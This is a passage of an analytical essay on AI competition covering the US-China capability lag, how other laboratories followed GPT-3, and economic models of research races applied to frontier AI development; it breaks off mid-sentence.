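Promoting a claim does not make it false, and some people who repeated this one believed it. The skeptical sources are also less independent than their number suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote several, and the Transformer article draws on a paper he worked on. In their literature review, *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks give a less personal explanation, tracing the story mainly to officials and policy experts who treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

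It is harder to show that the rhetoric changed what China did. After the American controls, Beijing put much more money into its chip industry, including a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. This fits the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. But China had started the first such fund in 2014, before American fears of an AI race took hold, and it wanted independence in chips for many reasons. So far China has expanded its chip effort but has no visible state program for AGI.

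Rhetoric about competition with China has had a clearer effect on American politics. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. The year before, opponents of a Californian AI safety bill had warned that it would let China take the lead. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition with China is real, but that a strategy built only on speed and denying China chips could turn out worse than the threat.

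### How far behind were Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI has measured the lag between the two countries with an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The group counts the months between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to do so. In early 2026, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had caught up to each level after seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

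Almost all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download their parameters, while the leading American models were closed. This makes it hard to separate the gap between the countries from the gap between open and closed models. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged closed ones by roughly four to eight months, about the same as Epoch's average for China.

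Results also vary with the task. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. The department also runs the export controls and had an interest in showing an American lead, so independent tests deserve more weight.

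A lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. Suppose the length of the tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every T months. A follower that is L months behind can then handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If the follower is seven months behind and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, the leader's systems can complete tasks twice as long as the follower's. If the doubling time falls to three and a half months and the lag stays the same, the leader's systems can complete tasks four times as long.

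The measured lag of months rather than years supports both sides of the argument. It means that an American lead is not secure, as those who want to race have long warned, but also that the leader has little time to turn its advantage into dominance before others can do the same. The lag does not show whether Chinese companies are racing, since one could be seven months behind because it is racing and losing, or because it has found that following is cheaper.

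Delayed releases also make the comparison less exact, and tuning a model to well-known tests makes it look more capable than it is. Laboratories that are behind can also train on the answers of a competitor's published model, a method called distillation. Some of the Chinese progress that Epoch measured may therefore depend on American models. If so, the lag is a poor guide to how quickly China could advance without new American releases.

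## How rivals responded to GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. It withheld the model but explained its method, so every other laboratory could see what had worked and decide whether to copy it. It is fairly clear how the result changed what other laboratories did over the next two years, but somewhat less clear why.

### What the scaling law predicted

OpenAI did not train GPT-3 on a hunch. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published in January 2020 came from experiments on transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For each model they measured the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability p to the token that actually comes next:

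L = average of −ln(p)

A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in ten. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its loss depended on its number of parameters N:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5 percent. But the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a factor of 117, from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion:

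GPT-2: (8.8 × 10¹³ / (1.5 × 10⁹))^0.076 ≈ 2.30

GPT-3: (8.8 × 10¹³ / (1.75 × 10¹¹))^0.076 ≈ 1.60

The formula thus predicted a 30 percent fall in loss, with the typical probability of the right token rising from one in ten to one in five. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern put GPT-3's actual loss at about 1.73, a little worse than the predicted 1.60, as one would expect of a model that had less text than the formula assumes. Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared a number in bits with one in natural-logarithm units. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 in the same units as GPT-3's, so the fall was closer to a quarter. This is only a rough check, because the test texts also differed.

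Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

The scaling law described a pattern without explaining it. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law. So in early 2020 it was reasonable to doubt that a curve measured up to 1.5 billion parameters would continue to 175 billion. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend but wrote that the curve had to flatten eventually. Even Gwern, an enthusiast for large models, had thought it was starting to flatten. Other laboratories learned from GPT-3 that the curve continued to 175 billion parameters, which they could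 not have worked out from the earlier paper alone.

### What GPT-3 could do

Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a particular task well usually required fine-tuning, or training it further on thousands of labeled examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to do without this step. To get a translation, they gave GPT-3 some English sentences with their French versions, followed by a new English sentence, and the model continued the text. Its parameters did not change. They called this few-shot learning when the prompt contained several examples (typically 10 to 100), one-shot when it contained one, and zero-shot when it contained only an instruction.

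On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. The last score equaled or beat those of the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. On HellaSwag, the common-sense test on which the best programs had scored below 48 percent in 2019, GPT-3 scored 79.3 percent. Brown and colleagues also showed about 80 people a mixture of real news articles and ones GPT-3 had written from a headline. They told them apart only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

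But GPT-3 did little better than chance on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and it almost never managed to unscramble words that had been spelled backwards. A bug in the software meant to remove test questions from the training text had also left some in. OpenAI found the bug too late and judged retraining too expensive, so it dropped several tests and checked the others by rescoring GPT-3 on questions that did not appear in the training text. Most scores, including the one for HellaSwag, hardly changed.

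The most useful part of the paper for other laboratories was probably its comparison of eight models, which shared the same basic design but ranged in size from 125 million parameters up. The larger models did better on average across 42 tests and gained more from examples in the prompt. Readers could see that size had made the difference, and that they did not need to discover an undisclosed technique before building a similar model.

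### Selling access to the model

Two weeks after publishing the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI (2020) began selling access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. At first OpenAI admitted only selected customers. It gave three reasons for not publishing the model's parameters: it needed the revenue, few organizations could have run such a large model, and it could cut off anyone who misused the API but could not take back a published model.

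On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had licensed GPT-3 "exclusively", which gave it the right to use the model in its own products and services. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI would still sell access to everyone else. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's Kevin Scott told customers the license was a chance to expand Azure. Competitors could now try GPT-3 and read how OpenAI had made it, but they would have to train a model themselves if they wanted to own one like it.

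### Who followed, and when

For almost a year nobody appeared to. On 26 October 2020 Gwern noted that no comparable model had more than the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was older than GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) still called GPT-3 the largest known dense language model the following March. ("Dense" means that the network uses all its parameters for every token.)

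The first large followers of GPT-3 were in East Asia and worked mainly in their own languages. *PanGu-α* (2021) presents a Chinese model with up to 200 billion parameters and cites GPT-3 as the example of what such models can do. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), from South Korea's largest search company, Naver, makes the connection more directly by calling the company's HyperCLOVA model a Korean variant of GPT-3.

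The table shows the number of months between the GPT-3 paper and the day each developer made its model public. Where the developer gave the amount of training text, the compute figure is an estimate from the usual approximation.

| Model | Developer and country | Made public | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10²³ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, United States | May 2020 | 0 | 175 | 3.1 |
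| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | 11 | 200 | probably under 1 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 12 | 82 and 204 | up to 2.8 for the smaller version |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI, China | June 2021 | 12 | 1,750, not dense | unknown |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 14 | 178 | 3.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, United States | October 2021 | 16 | 530 | 8.6 |
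| Gopher | DeepMind, United Kingdom | December 2021 | 18 | 280 | 5.0 |
| LaMDA | Google, United States | January 2022 | 20 | 137 | 3.6 |
| PaLM | Google, United States | April 2022 | 22 | 540 | 25 |
| OPT-175B | Meta, United States | May 2022 | 23 | 175 | about 3 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu, China | August 2022 | 26 | 130 | 3.1 |

Parameter counts are a poor way to compare these models with GPT-3. Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used only some of them for each token. PanGu-α also had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers probably trained the full version on much less text.

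Compute is a better measure, and by that measure most rivals' models were close to GPT-3. Jurassic-1, LaMDA, OPT-175B and GLM-130B each took between 3 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ operations to train. Only three models in the table clearly used more compute than GPT-3. PaLM, which came 22 months after GPT-3, used the most, at eight times as much. OpenAI's result led many organizations to match it within about two years, but only the richest went beyond it.

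Gopher's publication date also makes DeepMind look slower than it was. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, appeared in December 2021, but DeepMind had trained the model in November and December 2020. It was therefore about seven months behind OpenAI in capability and 18 months behind in publishing. About three months after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern had asked whether DeepMind or Google Brain might be quietly building something like a GPT-4 and thought they lacked the vision, but DeepMind had Gopher by the end of that year.

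OpenAI's rivals repeated its mistake of training a large model on too little text. Gopher, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG were all trained on roughly as much text as GPT-3, about 300 billion tokens, although two of them were much larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a laboratory should increase the amount of training text in proportion to the size of the model. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It took about the same compute to train and did better on most tests. A laboratory that ignored Kaplan and colleagues' advice about the balance between size and text could have matched GPT-3 with roughly a third of the compute, but none is known to have done so before 2022.

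### What slowed the followers down

The most detailed study of this episode is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed in 2022. He spent about 500 hours on it, studied nine models closely and spoke or wrote to about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was dense, predicted text and took at least 10²³ operations to train.

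Cottier distinguished several ways for a technology to spread. A developer can publish the model, or another group can replicate it by training a network of the same design from scratch and getting scores within 2 percent of the original's. In incremental research, a group changes the method slightly and gets something as good or better. Two groups can also have the same idea independently. Nearly all the early followers did incremental research. The first successful deliberate replication was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. It narrowly met Cottier's 2 percent threshold on the 14 tests that both developers had used. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

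He concluded that compute was the biggest obstacle, followed by engineers who knew how to train such large models. He estimated that a typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 81 times. Text was cheap by comparison. Money and skill could partly replace each other. A developer with around $10 million for compute could afford some failed runs and needed perhaps four people with two years' experience of training models with at least a billion parameters. With only $2 million, it would have needed the staff and machines of one of the top three to seven laboratories.

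*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop held in October 2020. One participant compared training GPT-3 to a particle accelerator experiment because it took several teams with different skills. Participants guessed that a leading developer would have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. DeepMind took about that long to match GPT-3, but everyone else took longer.

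Copying GPT-3 became cheaper over time. Cottier estimated that Meta's final training run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's, partly because Nvidia's newer chips did far more computation per dollar. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped followers most, then free computing from sponsors, then open-source software for training large models.

These findings deserve moderate confidence. Cottier warned that many of his numbers could be off by a factor of ten and that he was generalizing from a few cases. The study's database is incomplete, and he noted on its cover sheet that he did not always use the most reliable sources. His ranking of obstacles rests partly on his judgment, but the table supports the ranking, since every model listed came from a large company, a well-funded start-up or a state-backed institution.

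### Why Google and DeepMind had not done it first

Google and DeepMind were behind because they did not know that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful, or that bigger models would keep improving so predictably. They did not lack money or skill. Cottier found that both laboratories already had the engineers, text and computers they needed. Google had invented the transformer, and Scott had described its infrastructure as years ahead of Microsoft's.

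Before the outcome was known, Gwern attributed the rivals' response to a disagreement about how to reach AGI. He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend millions on an experiment without an obvious product. DeepMind, he argued, believed in scaling only after someone had found the right algorithm for each ability, so it preferred to work on one ability at a time. Because it had Google's money, it had no reason to hurry. He thought OpenAI, which was smaller, would have lost if it had competed using DeepMind's approach. Betting on size gave OpenAI a chance to win, and it had little to lose if the bet failed. Sutskever had likewise said that neural networks had needed data and compute, and then "conviction" that combining them would work.

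Outside the laboratories, the first reaction to GPT-3 was mostly indifference. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, describes a consensus in 2020 that OpenAI had wasted a lot of money on modest gains in test scores. Skeptics could also accept the scaling law and still doubt its importance. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicts that bigger models would make wonderful tools but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. This was a coherent reason not to spend $10 million, though the forecast has held up poorly.

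Gwern's account explains the wait before GPT-3 better than the wait after it. He doubted that many organizations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race, but DeepMind changed course within months. In a note dated October 2025, he answered "Roughly, yes" to his earlier question of whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build models 100 times larger.

### The chatbots Google would not release

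Google already had its own chatbot, Meena, when GPT-3 appeared. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, had started it as a side project and recruited colleagues to help. His collaborator Noam Shazeer told Business Insider (2023) that these colleagues neglected their day jobs to work on it. In January 2020, Google published a paper describing Meena, which it had trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

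*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, says that the team behind Google's chatbot Meena wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, then joined the project, and the team built a more powerful version called LaMDA. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, showed an audience two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane, but the public could not try it. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year and started a company, Character, to sell chatbots.

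In May 2022, Google again considered releasing LaMDA. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, the company decided against it after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused an internal dispute. Google later fired him.

People gave different reasons for Google's caution. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product people could safely use every day. Shazeer thought the company did not expect a chatbot to become popular enough to justify the risk to its reputation. Most of Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022 came from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that made things up could have damaged users' trust in the search engine. Shazeer had left to start a competitor and the spokesman had Google's reputation to defend, but their accounts are compatible. Google risked more than a start-up did by releasing an unreliable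 chatbot, and it did not foresee the benefits of releasing a good one.

OpenAI's ChatGPT changed that calculation. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT because of ‘risk’*. They argued that a chatbot's mistakes could make people distrust Google's other products, Gizmodo reported. Fortune (2023), citing an internal memo, reported that within weeks Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA.

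LaMDA can't have become much safer in two months. Google said it often reconsidered when to release products and, given the excitement about chatbots, wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google delayed release from 2020 to 2023, but its researchers kept improving the model throughout.

### Learning from a rival or answering one

A laboratory might copy GPT-3 because it had learned that large models work, or because a competitor had one and it did not. A simple model separates the two. Suppose a laboratory thinks that a GPT-3-sized model has a probability p of being useful, would be worth V if it is, and costs c to build. It builds the model if

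p × V > c

In this example, success is worth $50 million (V) and the attempt costs $10 million (c). A laboratory that puts its chance of success (p) at 10 percent expects to get back $5 million, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. If OpenAI's paper raises p to 60 percent, the expected return is $30 million and the laboratory goes ahead. It would make the same decision if the paper came from a university department with nothing to sell.

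Rivalry adds a loss R in customers, staff or prestige for a laboratory that goes without a model that turns out to be useful. The condition becomes

p × (V + R) > c

With p at 10 percent, the laboratory would now build the model only if R were more than $50 million. The numbers are invented, but the distinction matters for the pace of progress. If the laboratories had all belonged to one organization, they would still have learned from GPT-3's success, and probably sooner, but the pressure from R would have disappeared.

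DeepMind seems to have responded to GPT-3 mostly by learning from it. It had the means to build a similar model before May 2020 but used them only after GPT-3 had shown what they could achieve. It then kept Gopher secret for a year, which would be odd if it wanted to win back customers or attention. But it could still have been racing privately to build AGI, and it may have started planning Gopher before it saw GPT-3.

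The organizations that announced similar models had different motives. GPT-3 had learned mainly from English text, which left an opening for Naver in Korean and Huawei in Chinese. AI21 sold Jurassic-1 through an API, competing directly with OpenAI. Microsoft had already licensed GPT-3 when it helped build Megatron-Turing NLG, so it was not simply trying to get a model it lacked. Meta built OPT-175B as a replica of GPT-3 and gave researchers its parameters, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's. BigScience made BLOOM available to anyone. Some of this duplication would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had released GPT-3's parameters.

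Google's release of Bard after ChatGPT is the clearest case of a company acting because of a rival's product. But Google also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot, which Shazeer thought the company had not believed. Most of the evidence from 2020 to 2022 suggests that companies were influenced more by what they learned from each other than by rivalry, and that rivalry became more important once there was a large market to lose.

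Competition may have mattered more before GPT-3 than after it. OpenAI trained the model partly because it could not beat DeepMind using DeepMind's approach. If there had been only one organization, run by people who thought like DeepMind's leaders, it might have put off the experiment for years, though a team inside it might have persuaded them to try it sooner. This argument for competition depends on several groups having different beliefs, not on their being in a hurry.

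### Publication as a channel for speed

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws, it would have taken six months for someone else to discover one or the other, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. This is the closest there is to a figure for how much OpenAI's openness sped up its rivals, but it is one well-informed person's judgment, not a measurement. It also covers only the time to discovery, and a laboratory would have needed more time to act on what it found.

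The value of the GPT-3 paper depended on the reader. Cottier thought the news that GPT-3 worked was nearly all that mattered to Google and DeepMind. Gwern made the same point by citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built, because scientists who know a problem has an answer are already halfway to finding it.

Smaller groups needed published details to replicate GPT-3. OpenAI had published the model's training settings, such as how quickly to adjust the parameters at each stage. Cottier estimated that such information saves a replicator about 8 percent of its compute, and that it saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of open-source training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta, which had more engineers, by only about two weeks.

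Laboratories could also slow others down by delaying publication. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-3 by four months and DeepMind delayed publishing Gopher by nine months, in both cases partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thought both delays had significantly slowed the spread of such models, though he did not estimate by how much.

In 2022 he gave a 70 percent probability that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than before, to protect their lead and their products and to avoid regulation and misuse. In March 2023 OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, the kind of detail that had helped EleutherAI and Meta. But anyone could pay to use GPT-4 and see what it did, so OpenAI could not sell the model without showing its rivals that such a model was possible.

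## When competition speeds up research and when it does not

GPT-3 led other laboratories to build large models of their own, but nobody can rerun those years with fewer laboratories to see how much later the same models would have appeared. Since the late 1970s, economists have used mathematical models to work out when an extra rival should lead to an earlier discovery. These economic models leave out a great deal, but they show which assumptions are needed to conclude that competition speeds up research.

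### The patent race

In a patent race, several firms spend money on research and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, treated discovery as a matter of luck with a constant hazard rate. If a laboratory's hazard rate h is 10 percent a year, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in the next year, however long it has already been trying. The probability that it is still waiting after t years is

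e^(−h × t)

and the average wait is 1/h, or 10 years in this case.

If three laboratories work independently, each with a hazard of 10 percent per year, the probability that none has made the discovery after t years is e^(−0.1 × t) multiplied by itself three times, or e^(−0.3 × t). The hazards add up, so the average wait for the first discovery is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years.

| Laboratories | Hazard of each | Total hazard | Expected wait |
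|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10 years |
| Three, each as big as the first | 10% | 30% | 3.3 years |
| Three, each spurred on by the others | 15% | 45% | 2.2 years |
| Three that split one laboratory's resources | 3.3% | 10% | 10 years |

Most of the time saved in this example comes from having more laboratories. Tripling their number shortens the average wait by 6.7 years, to 3.3 years, and working harder shortens it by only another 1.1. A single organization with three independent teams of the same size would also take 3.3 years on average. If the three laboratories instead split the money and people that one would have had, and each laboratory's output falls in proportion, the discovery comes no sooner.

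The effect of rivalry therefore depends largely on whether it increases the total effort. Anthropic's founding was a mixed case, because its first researchers came from OpenAI (last row of the table) but its investors may have added new money (second row).

### Do rivals make each laboratory try harder?

In Loury's model, each firm decides at the start how much to spend. Spending x buys it a hazard of h(x). If W is the value of the prize, a the combined hazard of all its rivals and r the rate at which it discounts future money, its expected profit is

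W × h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

The faster a firm's rivals are likely to make the discovery, the less likely that firm is to win the prize. Loury found that once there are at least two firms, each additional one makes all of them spend less. The first discovery still comes earlier on average, because more firms are looking for it.

Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in 1980. In their model, firms pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins. Adding rivals then makes each firm spend more, because the race ends sooner and the firm has to pay for its extra speed for less time.

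A numerical example shows how much the timing of costs matters. Suppose the hazard grows with the square root of spending, the discount rate is 10 percent, and a laboratory without rivals would choose a hazard of 10 percent. If laboratories pay in advance, as in Loury's model, three competitors each choose a hazard of about 8.5 percent, and the expected wait is 3.9 years. If they pay as they go, as in Lee and Wilde's model, each chooses about 12.7 percent, and the expected wait is 2.6 years. AI laboratories have both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centers years ahead but can cut salaries and rented computing much sooner. The theory therefore does not settle whether a new competitor makes an existing laboratory try harder.

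A faster race is not always better for society. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found in a 1980 paper that discoveries in a market can come too early or too late from society's point of view. In Loury's model, each firm ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances, so too many firms enter and together they spend too much. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, calls the wasteful patent race the leading potential example of excessive innovation. In theory, this happens when the winner profits mainly by taking business from rivals rather than by expanding the market. He considers such cases exceptional, because new products usually benefit society far more than the firms that develop them.

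There are also cases in which the number of firms makes no difference. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, let each firm run as many parallel projects as it likes. If two firms succeed, they compete on price until neither earns anything, so a new project pays only if every other project fails. Let p be a project's chance of success, V the prize and K the number of projects already under way anywhere in the industry. One more project is worth

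p × (1 − p)^K × V

Suppose p is 10 percent, the prize is $100 million and a project costs $4 million. The ninth project is worth $4.3 million and the tenth only $3.9 million, so the industry stops at nine, whether one firm runs them all or nine firms run one each.

### Splitting and duplicating effort

The table's last row assumed that a laboratory with a third of the resources has a third of the hazard. If returns diminish instead, splitting up a laboratory speeds up discovery. For example, if the hazard is proportional to the square root of resources, each third has a hazard of 5.8 percent. Their combined hazard is 17.3 percent, which shortens the wait from 10 years to 5.8. This is the argument for having several small teams with different ideas.

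Training a large model is different, because a laboratory needs many chips working together. OpenAI's final run for GPT-3 took about 15 days on 10,000 chips. If three laboratories had split those chips equally, each would have needed about 44 days to train roughly the same model. Whether splitting resources helps or hurts therefore depends on whether progress at the time comes from new ideas or from large training runs.

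Hazards also add up only if the laboratories work independently and on different things. Suppose that one of 12 approaches to a problem works, nobody knows which, and trying one takes a laboratory three months. A single laboratory needs 19.5 months on average. Three laboratories that divide the list and share their results need 7.5 months. If the three keep their failures secret and each picks from the list at random, they need 10.6 months on average, because they waste time on approaches a rival has already ruled out.

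Laboratories that compete in secret thus make progress much faster than a single laboratory with a third of their combined resources, but more slowly than they would if they cooperated. This matters more now than it did in 2020, because OpenAI and others have stopped publishing how they train their best models. However, the example assumes a fixed number of laboratories, and fewer investors might fund the search if rivals could copy every result immediately.

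### When the runner-up stops running

In early models of patent races, firms cannot see how their rivals are doing. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races that take several steps to win and in which firms can see each other's progress. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try hardest when they are close together.

Suppose two laboratories each need two breakthroughs to win, and each breakthrough is equally likely to come from either of them. At the start, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Once one makes the first breakthrough, the other has to make the next two, so its chance drops to 25 percent. Its original budget may no longer make sense at those odds, so it cuts back. That lowers its chances further, and the leader can then ease off too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*,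 call this the discouragement of laggards.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which was also the faster one. But they were choosing how to run a race they had already entered, while a company that has fallen behind can also withdraw or copy the leader cheaply.

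In 2019, Kevin Scott estimated that Microsoft was years behind Google, and the company responded by investing in OpenAI. This fits Harris and Vickers's model only if the race still had many steps to go, or if Microsoft cared more about its search and cloud businesses than about winning. A firm with an existing business to protect has a reason to keep up even if it will probably never lead.

### The inverted U

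If rivalry sometimes spurs firms on and sometimes discourages them, its effect may reverse as competition increases. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and took low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

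They explained the shape by how close firms are to each other in technology. When two firms are evenly matched, stronger competition lowers what each earns without innovating, so both innovate to get ahead. If one firm is far ahead, stronger competition lowers what the follower would earn by catching up, so the follower innovates less. Industries with weak competition tend to contain more evenly matched firms, which have a stronger incentive to innovate as competition increases. As it does, more industries come to have a clear leader and a follower with less reason to innovate.

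The finding is less solid than its fame suggests. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American companies and found a mildly negative relationship rather than an inverted U. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier capabilities. AI laboratories would be hard to place on the curve, because a laboratory that loses money while it builds data centers may or may not face strong competition.

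The effect of competition also depends on how long the winner can keep others from using its innovation. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the theory, Gilbert (2006) concludes that more competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate if the innovator gets exclusive rights, and generally weakens it if others can use the innovation too. He notes important exceptions and finds only some support in the data.

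Nobody had exclusive rights to the idea of a very large language model. If a new capability earns $1 billion a month until a competitor matches it, it is worth $20 billion if that takes 20 months but only $7 billion if it takes seven. Fast followers therefore reduce the reward for going first, although they also make it more dangerous for the leader to stop. In patent-race theory, only the winner gets a prize, so the theory overstates how much firms will rush if second place pays nearly as well.

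### Why few contenders enter

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, asked how many teams would compete for AGI in the first place. They used an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets anything. A team that puts in effort x against a rival's effort y wins with probability

p = a × x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the best chance the team could ever have, given its technology, and b reflects how hard the problem is. If neither team wins, there is no AGI. Each unit of effort costs c, as a fraction of the prize. Naudé and Dimitri assumed that a team wants to maximize its chance of winning and will spend up to the point where it expects to break even. It reaches this point when the two teams' combined effort equals

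ρ = a/c − b

They call ρ the team's competition coefficient. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and both teams have a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, but one has lower costs, with c = 0.5 against 0.625. Their coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6. The lower-cost team raises its effort to 0.8, spending $40 billion for a 40 percent chance of winning. The other would lose money at any level of effort, so it stays out. With more teams, only those tied for the highest coefficient take part. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the field would never be large and estimated that it had no more than about half a dozen serious contenders in 2018.

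Naudé and Dimitri guessed well about the number of large contenders, which was small in 2020. Their evidence was weaker, because they relied on American machine learning patents. Amazon, IBM and Google were far ahead in these, but OpenAI would not have stood out in patent counts.

Their sharpest result also depends on what the strongest team wants. If it maximizes profit instead of its chance of winning, it tries less hard, and a weaker team may find it worthwhile to enter. (One sentence in their literature review reverses this, but the derivation and the conclusion agree.) Counting rivals can therefore be misleading even about the direction of the effect. In the example, the stronger team's effort drops from 0.8 to 0.16 and the weaker one enters with 0.44. There are now two contenders instead of one, but their combined effort is only 0.6, and the chance that anyone builds AGI falls slightly,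 from 40 to 37.5 percent.

Naudé and Dimitri also added a second prize to their model, for a result that falls short of AGI but still has value. This prize raises every team's coefficient and therefore its effort. They had a government prize in mind, but sales of chatbots and coding tools have since had a similar effect, because a laboratory that never builds AGI can still earn back part of its spending. A tax on the winner would reduce effort.

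### Gan's model of the last stretch

None of these models gives an answer in months for AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to calculate one for a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan measures capability during this period by an index F that runs from 0 to 1.

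F rises at a speed of

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it devotes to making its models more capable. Gan sets ε at one half, so a laboratory has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed. φ(F) represents AI's own contribution to research, which makes progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning for the same compute.

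Under these assumptions, a laboratory that uses half its compute for research finishes in 18 months. For any other share x, in percent, the number of months T follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Cutting research by half, to 25 percent, delays the finish by only four months, from 18 months to 22, because the laboratory is slower at first but reaches the later stages with more chips. Only an enormous cut would delay the finish by years.

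Delay is valuable in the model because it makes a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI, less likely. The hazard of catastrophe rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety researchers learn more. A slower laboratory is exposed to each level of danger for longer, but knows more about safety when it reaches that level. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month".

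Three equal laboratories then decide how fast to go. If a common rule sets the same research share for all of them, a month of delay only postpones their profits, a loss that Gan puts at 0.25 percent a month. As a group, the laboratories do best to keep delaying until another month would reduce the total hazard by less than that.

A laboratory deciding by itself has two more reasons to hurry:

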